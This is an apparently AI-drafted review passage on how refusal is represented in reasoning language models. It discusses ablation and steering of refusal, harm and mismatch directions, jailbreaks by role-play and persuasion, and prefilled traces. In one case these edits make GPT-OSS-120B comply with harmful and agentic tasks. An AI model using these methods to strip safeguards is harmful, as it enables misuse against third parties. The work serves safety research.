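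This pattern may arise because the signal at the end of the prompt makes the model write a cautious trace, and the activations in that trace then lead to the refusal. Removing either signal would then be enough to prevent the refusal. Redundant copies of one signal would not produce this pattern, because removing one copy would leave the other to trigger the refusal. This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to test by ablating the end-of-instruction direction and measuring how far the projection on the trace direction falls. Both edits may instead damage something else that refusal needs.

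### The loss on harmless reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested that possibility for the trace direction on three benchmarks of harmless but difficult problems: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. Ablation reduced performance in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5–30% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60% of problems would then solve 42–57%. Arditi and colleagues saw an average loss of under 1% when they ablated refusal directions in chat models. But their benchmarks were easier, and a small disturbance at every token has far more chances to cause an error over a long trace.

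The causal argument for a refusal direction depends on the edit being specific. If ablation removes refusal and little else, the natural explanation is that the direction controls refusal. If it also makes the model worse at mathematics, some of the lost refusals could be a side effect of worse reasoning. A reasoning model often has to reach a refusal by identifying what a request would enable, considering an innocent interpretation and recalling a rule, and worse reasoning could disrupt any of these steps.

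General damage can't be the whole explanation. The evaluator gives high scores only to specific and convincing answers, and a badly broken model would not average 0.888. The direction may plausibly represent something broader than refusal, such as a tendency to stop and check. A model could use that tendency to check both whether a request is harmful and whether a calculation is right. The direction would then have a causal role in refusal, but measuring it would not isolate the strength of the safety signal at that point in the trace. Counting how often edited models check their work on mathematics problems would help decide this, as would ablating random directions and comparing the losses.

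There is no benchmark result for the end-of-instruction direction. That is the result most worth having, because 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B traces failed to finish.

### Distilled models and a model trained on safety policies

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason over written safety policies. The two distilled models had no comparable policy and presumably learned most of their caution by imitating R1's traces. The examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print show the difference. GPT-OSS-20B's unedited trace takes a few short sentences to identify the request as disallowed, cite policy and conclude that it must refuse. The distilled models' traces contain speculation about why someone would ask, followed by a lengthy discussion of legality and ethics.

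GPT-OSS-20B, the model with policy training, refused 93.4% of the held-out prompts, compared with 38.7% and 29.8% for the distilled models. Ablating the trace direction cut its refusal rate to 3.5%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate after ablation, so the policy training did not make refusals hard to remove.

The 24 shared prompts are a fairer comparison because all four models initially refuse them. On these prompts, GPT-OSS-20B resisted ablation of the trace direction better than the distilled models, scoring 0.519 compared with their 0.888 and 0.713. But Qwen3-8B resisted it just as well, scoring 0.498, so the gap may have little to do with policy training. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the other three models and has a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which processes each token with only part of the network.

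In two example traces written under ablation, the model still wrote that the request was harmful but no longer went on to refuse. In its edited trace, Qwen3-8B wrote more than once that the requested act is illegal and raised the option of adding warnings. Its answer opens with a warning and then complies. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly mentioned the need for care in its edited trace and suggested that the request might be for fiction, and its answer adopts that framing. The researchers picked these examples, one from each model, to illustrate successful edits, so they are only a hint. But they fit the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, and that a direction can control refusal without erasing the recognition of harm.

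### Eleven directions and one effect

If two extraction points in one model give different directions, it may be a mistake to look for a single "refusal direction". Joad and colleagues test this most fully, although their three models are chat models that write no trace. Their eleven directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4–0.6 with one another. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because a direction recomputed from new prompts in the same category typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more with the original.

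A similarity of around 0.5 sounds like a substantial shared component, but the method can produce it without one. Ten of the eleven directions drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose that two refusal categories have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that the harmless prompts have mean $\nu$, and that all three points lie the same distance $d$ apart, so that the two categories are no more like each other than either is like the harmless prompts. Then

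$$\cos(\mu_1 - \nu,\ \mu_2 - \nu) = \frac{d^2 + d^2 - d^2}{2d^2} = 0.5.$$

The three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at $\nu$ is 60 degrees. Evidence that the prompt and trace directions share something therefore has to come from steering experiments.

Joad and colleagues tested the eleven directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. When steered strongly enough along any one direction, including the one for incomplete requests, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe the directions as one shared control knob.

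That description depends on the steering strength. When a model refuses nearly everything, all directions look the same. At a weaker setting, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% for several of the non-safety directions to 82% for the direction derived from requests for professional advice. All the directions push towards refusal, but some do so much more readily than others.

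Different refusal directions also produce different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had another model classify the replies. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own limits, such as being a text-based AI without a body. With the direction from ordinary safety refusals, every refusal cited harm, illegality or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama-3-8B, where the first direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind of reply (48%).

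The ablation results were less uniform. On harmful prompts that each model had refused, removing a single category's direction reversed 0% to 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% to 39.1% in Llama, and 0.9% to 73.5% in Qwen-7B. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1%, respectively. The single-category figures are surprisingly low. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the safety direction makes refusals on safety-related categories collapse, yet in Gemma it reversed only 1.8% of refusals in a pool where about 65% of the prompts belong to such categories. Those results come from different test sets, but that alone does not easily explain the gap.

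To explain the shared effect, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A common core of features fired more on refused prompts than on answered ones in all eleven categories, while other features were tied to particular styles or topics. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of mostly the same features. Some of that overlap may also come from the shared pool of harmless prompts, since a feature that rarely fires on those prompts will stand out in every category.

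The difference between adding and removing a direction matters for experiments on traces. If a researcher adds a refusal vector late in a trace and refusal returns, the result does not show which signal had gone missing, because a vector from a different kind of refusal might have worked just as well. Measuring only one direction has a similar limit. One refusal-related direction could fade over a long trace while another stayed constant, and researchers who tracked only the first would report decay.

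### A fixed push that barely works

All of these edits rest on the assumption that a direction which controls a behaviour in one setting will also control it in another. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, tested that assumption on cognitive biases instead of refusal. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture and was used in the caution experiments. Each question had a tempting wrong answer, such as one that ignores how common something is. They trained probes on activations from before the model starts to write, then steered by a constant amount along the probe's direction.

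On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, steering moved the chat model's rate of tempting wrong answers smoothly between 31% and 69%. In the distilled model, the largest range found across four layers was 5 percentage points, and the effect had no consistent relation to steering strength. A probe could still detect the bias in the distilled model's activations.

One explanation is that the trace lets the model recover, since it computes its answer from a long text that the push may hardly have altered. Another is that the direction from before the trace no longer fits the activations inside it. In support of this, Liu and Sreedhar found that how well a linear boundary separates the two kinds of answer changes over the trace. The push may also have been too weak for this model. In follow-up tests around the final answer, which again found no effect, the edit had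 barely changed the model's predicted probabilities on the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this kind of fixed push can fail, and leave open whether a recalibrated or changing one would work.

Fixed edits can work on this model, since ablating the caution direction removed nearly all its refusals. That direction came from the trace, while the bias direction and the end-of-instruction direction, which reached only 0.294, came from before it. Yang and colleagues' 94% does not fit this pattern. Extracting a bias direction from the distilled model's own traces and repeating the test would show whether the extraction point caused the difference.

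## Separate directions for harm, refusal and mismatch in GPT-OSS-120B

A refusal direction computed as a difference of means can mix harm with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model. It also found a third direction that tracks whether the trace fits the prompt.

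### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that mark the end of the instruction from the prompts of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusal of plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The models still received the whole request, so part of what produces refusal seems to form only at the template tokens.

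To find out what the activations encode at each position, they needed requests where harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about the "strangle", a strategy in options trading. They then compared each activation $h$ with the average for refused harmful requests, $\mu_{RH}$, and the average for answered harmless ones, $\mu_{AH}$:

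$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH}).$$

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored below zero, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last end-of-instruction token, the pattern reversed and the activations grouped by refusal.

The two steering directions are differences of means at these two positions:

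$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{answered}}.$$

The two directions have different labels, but the first average in each subtraction comes mainly from harmful requests that the model refused. The directions differ mostly in the token position at which activations are taken. Their cosine similarity is low, around 0.1 in Llama-2, but this is weak evidence of two separate concepts because activations at different tokens differ for many reasons.

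*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives another reason to discount it. In the four models tested, activations at the last tokens before the model starts writing varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary text positions, activations in the three chat models among them varied along more than 33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture itself favours a near-right angle between what a model represents about a text and what it is about to do.

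### Steering the judgment or the reply

Zhao and colleagues got better evidence from steering, adding each direction to the activations of harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much smaller effect in the other two models, perhaps because perceived harm isn't always enough to trigger refusal.

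Refusals alone don't distinguish the harm direction from the refusal direction, because a model also refuses when it treats a request as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harm direction should then make the model answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

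Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped answers on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", and steering against it flipped answers on harmful requests to "No". The same direction produced refusals in one task and an affirmative word in the other, so it can't simply be promoting the stock vocabulary of refusal.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Pushing towards refusal left the answer to harmless requests at "No", and pushing away from it left the answer to harmful ones at "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. But a push towards refusal would also favour the word "No", so the test could have missed a change in judgment. They also applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost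 no effect when applied to the request tokens alone. A test with neutral answer labels and the same token positions for both directions would be easier to interpret.

Writing "No" is also different from declining to answer. The LessWrong commenter jamies asked whether the refusal direction would make the model decline if the question didn't restrict it to two answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar effect in a reasoning model. On a classification task, steering the model away from compliance made it say that it couldn't assist, while steering it away from perceived harm made it label the input safe.

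### How durable the harm signal is

Zhao and colleagues averaged $s$ over all layers at each position, giving each request a harm score and a refusal score. Attacks that append optimised tokens or wrap a request in a role-play template generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but some of these prompts kept a high harm score. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative as well. Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies made the models answer new harmful requests but hardly changed the harm score.

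Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training checkpoints, suggests why refusal is the easier of the two to change. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and later training only rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, so later training built most of it. Ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgments, which went from 0.75 to 0.73.

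Moral judgment involves more than recognizing harm, though. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a single harm direction and hardly at all to the wider moral content, while in Llama-3.1-8B it responded to both. The harm signal may affect refusal directly in some models and be only one of several inputs in others.

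The harmfulness direction also varies with the category of harm. Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen2 away from harm on hateful and violent requests, then counted how often it classified them as harmless. It did so every time with a direction from the same category, 32% of the time with one from political campaigning, and 52% of the time with the average direction over all categories. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which followed OLMo-3 through training, likewise found that the subcategories share a structured space but do not converge on one direction.

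This limits what the harm score can measure. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On a moderation dataset from another source, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few dozen examples from that dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%. A low harm score may therefore mean only that the examples used to find the direction didn't include that kind of harm. Reasoning traces move between topics, so the score along one harm direction could fall even while the model still detects the harm.

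### Three vectors in a reasoning model

All of Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from small chat models. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that its weights and full trace are open, so researchers can edit its activations and its trace together. The workshop study did this by combining steering with counterfactual prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of a trace that the model would not have written itself, such as harmless reasoning after a harmful prompt, and the model continues from there. This lets researchers change the trace while keeping the prompt the same. Without prefilling, a harmful prompt normally leads to cautious reasoning in the trace, and no one can tell whether the prompt or the trace produced the refusal.

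The study identifies three separable directions in the residual stream.

| Vector | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmfulness of the prompt, before any deliberation | Behaviour shifts smoothly, but strong steering degrades capability |
| Mismatch | Whether the prompt and the trace fit together | Negative steering brings abrupt compliance, positive steering brings self-doubt and loops |
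| Refusal | Refusing as opposed to complying | Brittle, with the model falling into endless deliberation |

The abstract gives no rates, extraction positions or steering strengths for these effects, so it is unclear how strongly the harmful vector can be applied before the damage begins. The smaller that range is, the weaker the smooth response is as evidence. If the damage begins as soon as refusal changes, worse reasoning could explain some of the change, as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablations.

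### Why the best separator steers badly

The refusal vector has the highest linear separability of the three, meaning that a linear boundary on the activations along it separates refusals from compliance most accurately, but it is the least effective for steering. A probe can be accurate even when the direction it finds has no effect on behaviour, and a simple model shows how this happens.

Suppose that the two classes have means a distance $\Delta$ apart along some direction, and that each class spreads around its mean in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With equally many refusals and compliant replies, a threshold halfway between the means sorts them with accuracy

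$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effect of a small push $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ on the model's tendency to refuse, $f$, is approximately $\alpha\, v^\top \nabla f$. The accuracy depends on how activations are distributed. The effect depends on what later computation does with them, and neither formula determines the other.

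Suppose, for example, that refusal depends on perceived harm and several other factors, and that a separate quantity only records whether the model refuses. Perceived harm has $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$, while the record has $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. A probe on perceived harm is right 69% of the time, and a probe on the record 98%. But steering the record has no effect, because no later step uses it.

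Steering along the refusal vector in GPT-OSS-120B plainly disrupts the model, so the vector isn't idle in this way. A small spread could explain both of its properties, because a small $\sigma$ makes a signal easy to read and also means that a push soon leaves the range in which the model normally operates. In the example, a push of 4 is two standard deviations along harm but eight along the record. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal signal in OLMo-3 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B lies among the tenth of dimensions with the least variance. The explanation is a guess for the 120B model, and testing it would only require expressing each steering strength in standard deviations.

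The order of computation may matter too. *How Models Say No* reports that probes on GPT-OSS-20B detect harmful content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, whereas the refusal decision settles only around layer 20. Steering an early harm signal can act through the model's normal processing between recognising harm and refusing. Changing only the later refusal signal leaves the earlier signals intact, so the model may repeatedly generate text that conflicts with the steering and then reconsider it. GPT-OSS-20B had similar trouble finishing its traces when Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated its end-of-instruction direction.

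Yang and colleagues, however, steered a distilled Llama model effectively with a refusal direction, so these directions are not brittle in all reasoning models. The comparison covers only two models, and differences in training, size or steering method could explain the different results.

### Whether mismatch works as a gate

Combining negative mismatch steering with a harmless prefilled trace made GPT-OSS-120B comply with harmful prompts when neither intervention alone did. It did less collateral damage than refusal steering. The effect also extended to AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step harmful tasks that require tools, so the model did more than write compliant-sounding text.

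The study interprets refusal as an interaction between an intuitive harm signal, the explicit reasoning in the trace and a coupling mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides the intuition. The mismatch vector implements this coupling. In a simplified version, let $h$ be the harm signal from the prompt, $t$ the verdict of the trace and $w$ the weight that the trace receives. The model refuses when

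$$m = (1 - w)\,h + w\,t$$

is positive. Take a harmful prompt with $h = 4$, and suppose that negative mismatch steering raises $w$ from 0.3 to 0.8.

| | Wary trace ($t = 4$) | Harmless prefilled trace ($t = -4$) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering ($w = 0.3$) | 4, refuses | 1.6, refuses |
| Negative mismatch steering ($w = 0.8$) | 4, refuses | −2.4, complies |

Models with and without the gate both reproduce the finding that only the combination works. If the margin starts at 4 and each intervention subtracts 2.5 without any gate, either one alone leaves 1.5, and the two together leave −1.

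Prefilling the trace for a harmless prompt with a claim that the prompt is dangerous would distinguish the two accounts. Here $h = -4$ and $t = 4$. Under the gate account, negative mismatch steering gives more weight to the trace and moves the margin from −1.6 to 2.4, so the model should start refusing. If the steering is just another push towards compliance, it should make refusal less likely.

The reported effects of mismatch steering alone are mixed evidence for a gate that controls how much weight the model gives its trace. Positive steering leads to self-doubt and loops, which fits a disturbed relation between the model and its trace better than a plain push towards refusal. Negative steering leads to abrupt compliance, which is harder to explain by a pure gate, because a model that gave more weight to a wary trace should refuse more firmly. Perhaps negative steering also stops the model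 from writing a wary trace. Refusal steering and positive mismatch steering both lead to endless deliberation, so it would also help to know how much the two vectors overlap.

A harmless reasoning trace evidently did not override some harmful prompts, so GPT-OSS-120B does not simply follow whatever reasoning is in its context. However, Reblitz-Richardson writes that GPT-OSS-20B's own trace can lead it either to refuse or to comply. Both observations fit a model that weighs the prompt against the reasoning.

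### Reading harm and refusal along a trace

Because harm and refusal have separate directions, a fall in "the safety signal" over a long trace could mean several things. The table covers cases in which the model ends by complying with a harmful request.

| Harm signal late in the trace | Refusal signal late in the trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Something outweighs refusal, or later layers no longer use it |
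| Stable | Falls | The model still registers the harm, but this no longer produces refusal |
| Falls | Falls | Decay, or a trace that has recast the request as harmless |
| Falls | Stable | An earlier verdict persists without its original basis, and something else outweighs it |

If the harm signal stays stable while the refusal signal falls, this suggests that the model still represents the request as harmful. The refusal signal has weakened, but a competing signal may have suppressed it, which is closer to override than to decay. The remedy would be to tie refusal more tightly to harm, and *HARC* (2026) proposes doing this by coupling the two directions. A fall in both signals fits decay much better but doesn't establish it, because persuasive prompts lowered Zhao and colleagues' harm score without a long trace.

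Zhao and colleagues read the harm signal at the last token of the request, which comes before the trace, so nothing in the trace can change the reading. Only readings from later tokens can show a decline, and it is unclear how well the harm direction works there. Of the tokens they compared around the end of the prompt, requests separated clearly by harm only at the last request token.

If both signals fall, an experimenter can restore the harm signal to its earlier value late in the trace and see whether the refusal signal rises too. If it does, losing the harm signal probably contributed to the loss of refusal. If the refusal signal stays low, either the link between the two signals has weakened or the model doesn't use the restored direction at that position. Making the same edit soon after the start of the trace, where refusal still works, would help distinguish these two explanations.

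## How much of the outcome is settled before the trace unfolds

Decay and override both assume that something during the trace turns a likely refusal into compliance. But a model might in effect settle the outcome before it writes the trace, and the trace would then only elaborate on it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora argue roughly this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and concluded that thinking in these models is more like completing a prefix than deliberating about safety.

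### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues generated one response to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 benign prompts. They labeled an answer a refusal if at least three of four classifier models classified it as one. They then trained a probe to predict that label from the last-layer activation at the first token of the trace.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With a threshold to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) was 76–88%.

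A second probe, trained as a control on the text of the first token alone, reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60 with harmful and benign prompts pooled, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the activations. So the word itself doesn't predict the outcome well, but it was never likely to. For Olmo, the text probe scored exactly 0.500 with no spread, which is what we would see if every trace opened with the same token.

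A more demanding control would be a text classifier trained only on the prompts. The model has processed the whole request by the first token, so the probe may only be detecting the type of prompt. That alone could raise its AUROC considerably, because refusal rates differ so much between the collections of prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from one collection and 3.0% of those from another. The classifier would show how much of the probe's AUROC comes from such differences.

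Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. Their predictions were weak for most of the prompt and improved sharply at the end. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that, in chat models, refusal becomes readable only at the end of the prompt. But earlier probes are also at a disadvantage because the model hasn't yet read the whole request.

### The U-shaped curve

To follow the difference between refusals and compliant responses through the trace, Ri and colleagues divided each trace into 100 positions and computed a Fisher ratio at each one:

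$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average activations for traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. A high $J$ means the groups are far apart relative to their spread. In all four models, $J$ starts high, drops through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. Five other models show the same U shape, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

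The ratio can fall without any change in the refusal signal, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the signal decays and then recovers. At the first position, every trace follows the same template and many begin with the same word, so activations within a group vary little. Halfway through, one trace may be about the law while another is partway through a list, and the variance grows. If the gap between the averages stays at 2 while the variance rises from 4 to 16, $J$ falls from 1 to 0.25. Standardising the activations, as the researchers did, doesn't prevent this because it scales the gap along with the spread.

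The curve also measures the difference between two groups, not the level of refusal in either one. Separability can therefore rise at the end of the trace even if the refusal score drops there in traces that lead to harmful answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar dip when predicting whether a model would call an external tool, a decision unrelated to safety. They trained a separate probe at each position in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 before the trace began, dipped about 5% of the way through and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Varied wording is a less likely explanation for this dip, because a trained probe can learn to ignore variation irrelevant to the decision. The early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases, which suggests that models often return to their initial leaning after a period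 when it is harder to detect.

Another safety study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), found no early peak in probe performance. The researchers trained probes on s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples without further safety training. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers they find with the share of their safe predictions that are correct, rose steadily from about 50 at the start of the trace to 75–80 at the end.

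Part of that rise may come from the method, because Chan and colleagues trained this probe on complete traces and then applied it to partial ones. But probes trained for specific early positions did even worse, scoring only 35–40 when they had at most five sentences and had to predict far ahead. The two studies also used different models, metrics and prompts. Chan and colleagues ran this test on a single collection of 313 harmful requests, so recognising the type of prompt would have helped their probes less. It is therefore unclear whether the outcome is settled later in s1.1-7B than in the four models in the other study.

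### Fixing part of the trace

A more direct approach is to fix part of a trace and see whether the outcome still varies. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the answers from one cut, their continuation variance is the average of

$$4q(1-q),$$

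which is 0 when all the answers agree. A fair coin would average 0.875 with eight answers. After 20% of the trace, every model was already below 0.2. That is what we would get if about 23% of the cuts left the outcome to a coin flip and the rest left no doubt, or if about 6% of the answers at every cut went against the majority.

This is weaker evidence for an early decision than it seems. A fair coin is a generous baseline, because most prompts had the same majority outcome with and without thinking, and the variance may already have been low before the trace began. The answers could also agree with one another at 20% of the trace and again at 100%, but change between those points. Ri and colleagues found that compliance rose in most of the models as they were allowed more of their usual thinking, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal.

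How to interpret the result also depends on whether the model kept reasoning after the cut. The paper describes sampling "final responses" from each shortened trace, and in a related test the researchers forced the model to answer at that point. If they did the same here, the remaining 80% of the trace could not have changed the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used the better baseline, comparing how much the harmfulness score varied across all 25 answers to a prompt with how much it varied across the five answers that followed the same trace. Fixing the trace roughly halved the average standard deviation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 0.212 to 0.108, and cut it from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

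Some of this reduction comes from using smaller groups. Suppose that one answer in 25 is harmful by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.20. If they are split into five groups of five, four groups have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.40, so the average is 0.08. This is a 59% fall even though the trace has no effect. The Llama result could therefore overstate the influence of the trace considerably. The 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this explanation.

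### Opening sentences

There is no such doubt for some prompts, because different traces lead to opposite outcomes and each trace leads to its own outcome almost every time. For 32 of these prompts per model, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut.

In the distilled Llama model, the variation dropped sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the trace.

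They then gave the Llama model single opening sentences from its own traces and generated 15 responses from each. Sentences with nearly the same meaning led to very different results. For one request, two openings that described someone asking for help resulted in harmfulness scores of 0.00 and 0.07, while two that treated the question as the model's own project resulted in scores of 0.98 and 0.87.

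The 28 openings printed in the paper, which cover six requests, show the same contrast. All nine that describe a person making the request scored 0.07 or less. Seventeen take on the task in the first person. Of these, the four that mention helping or teaching another person scored between 0.00 and 0.39, and the other thirteen scored between 0.32 and 0.99. This may be because mentioning another person makes the model more likely to go on to discuss that person's motives, but nobody has tested this by changing only the pronouns.

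The openings came from the Llama model but had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned from R1's traces, so they may have picked up the same associations between opening phrases and refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches the form of deliberation without its full function, which would explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. They note that the models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause.

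On these prompts, the outcome can't have been settled before the trace. The activations at the end-of-instruction tokens are the same for every trace from a given prompt, yet one opening leads to refusal and another to compliance. But the researchers selected these prompts because their outcomes disagree, so the prompts don't show how common such disagreement is. A first-token probe can still have an AUROC of 0.9 overall, since it may do well on the many prompts with consistent outcomes and poorly on these.

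### Later sentences

Traces often appear to change course after the opening. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing between the two. They cut the trace before and after each swing, generated 100 answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates. Depending on the model, 71–92% of swings made no statistically significant difference. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

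The swings that mattered nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text. They were rare, at 0.09 to 0.19 per trace, but their share of all swings ranged from about 8% in Qwen3-8B to 28% in GPT-OSS-20B. The higher share fits GPT-OSS-20B's more gradual resampling results.

The later trace may still be able to change the outcome, even though it rarely does. Ri and colleagues also tested defences that insert safety text into the trace. One adds a short primer at the beginning, and another adds up to three reminders during the trace, when the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly falls. The table shows compliance with harmful prompts.

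| Model | No insertion | Primer at the start | Reminders during the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 80.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 32.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 21.3% |

In three of the four models, the reminders worked about as well as the primer. The comparison is rough because the wording and number of insertions differ, and some reminders may have come early. Both defences also made the models refuse more benign prompts. Olmo's refusal rate on these rose from 21.2% to 49.1% with the primer and to 44.9% with the reminders. New text in the trace changed a large share of Olmo's outcomes, which suggests that the decision was not final at the first token.

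### From decodable to decided

A probe can predict an outcome that the model has not yet computed. Suppose a model always works out in its trace that requests about a certain topic break a rule, and so refuses them. A probe that detects the topic at the first token will predict these refusals, even though the model would answer the requests if it skipped the trace.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations partway through its reasoning to predict the distribution of its answers to ten maths problems. As a control, they tried the same prediction using activations from a different model, Gemma-2-2B, that had processed the same text. Gemma has no access to Llama's internal state, so any success with Gemma's activations has to come from the text.

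The prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's activations, 0.19 with Gemma's, and 0.85 for a baseline that always picked the most common answer. Gemma's activations therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement over the baseline that Llama's did. The remaining tenth may reflect something specific to Llama's computation, or Gemma may just represent the text less well. Running this control on refusal, with another model processing the prompt, would take little effort.

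Chan and colleagues compared an activation probe with text-based monitors at the end of the trace. On s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 on one set of harmful requests was 69.1, compared with 52.1 for the best text-based monitor. The advantage was smaller on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 58.0 to 52.4. On that model, a text classifier beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2 on another measure, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the link between activations and safe answers may not be causal.

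The less a model needs its reasoning, the easier it seems to be to decode its answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes on five chat models predicted the final answer before any step-by-step reasoning. Their AUROC was at least 0.988 on two of the four tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. High AUROC for refusal is therefore some evidence that the trace contributes little on most prompts.

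But a model can refuse more often even as its first token becomes less informative. When Ri and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on safety traces from outside sources, the first-token AUROC fell by 0.11 on average. One such method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 41.0%, though it also raised refusals of benign prompts from 6.0% to 45.5%.

### The same push at different positions

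To find out whether the first token settles the outcome, an experimenter could push the activations by the same amount there and at later positions, then compare how many outcomes change. Both the number of edited tokens and the size of each push have to match. *U-Space* (2026), which steers uncertainty in language models, sets each push as a fraction of the activation's own length so that it is comparable across positions. Applied to refusal, over a window of $w$ tokens starting at position $k$, this becomes

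$$h'_t = h_t + \lambda \lVert h_t \rVert\, \hat r, \qquad t = k, \dots, k + w - 1.$$

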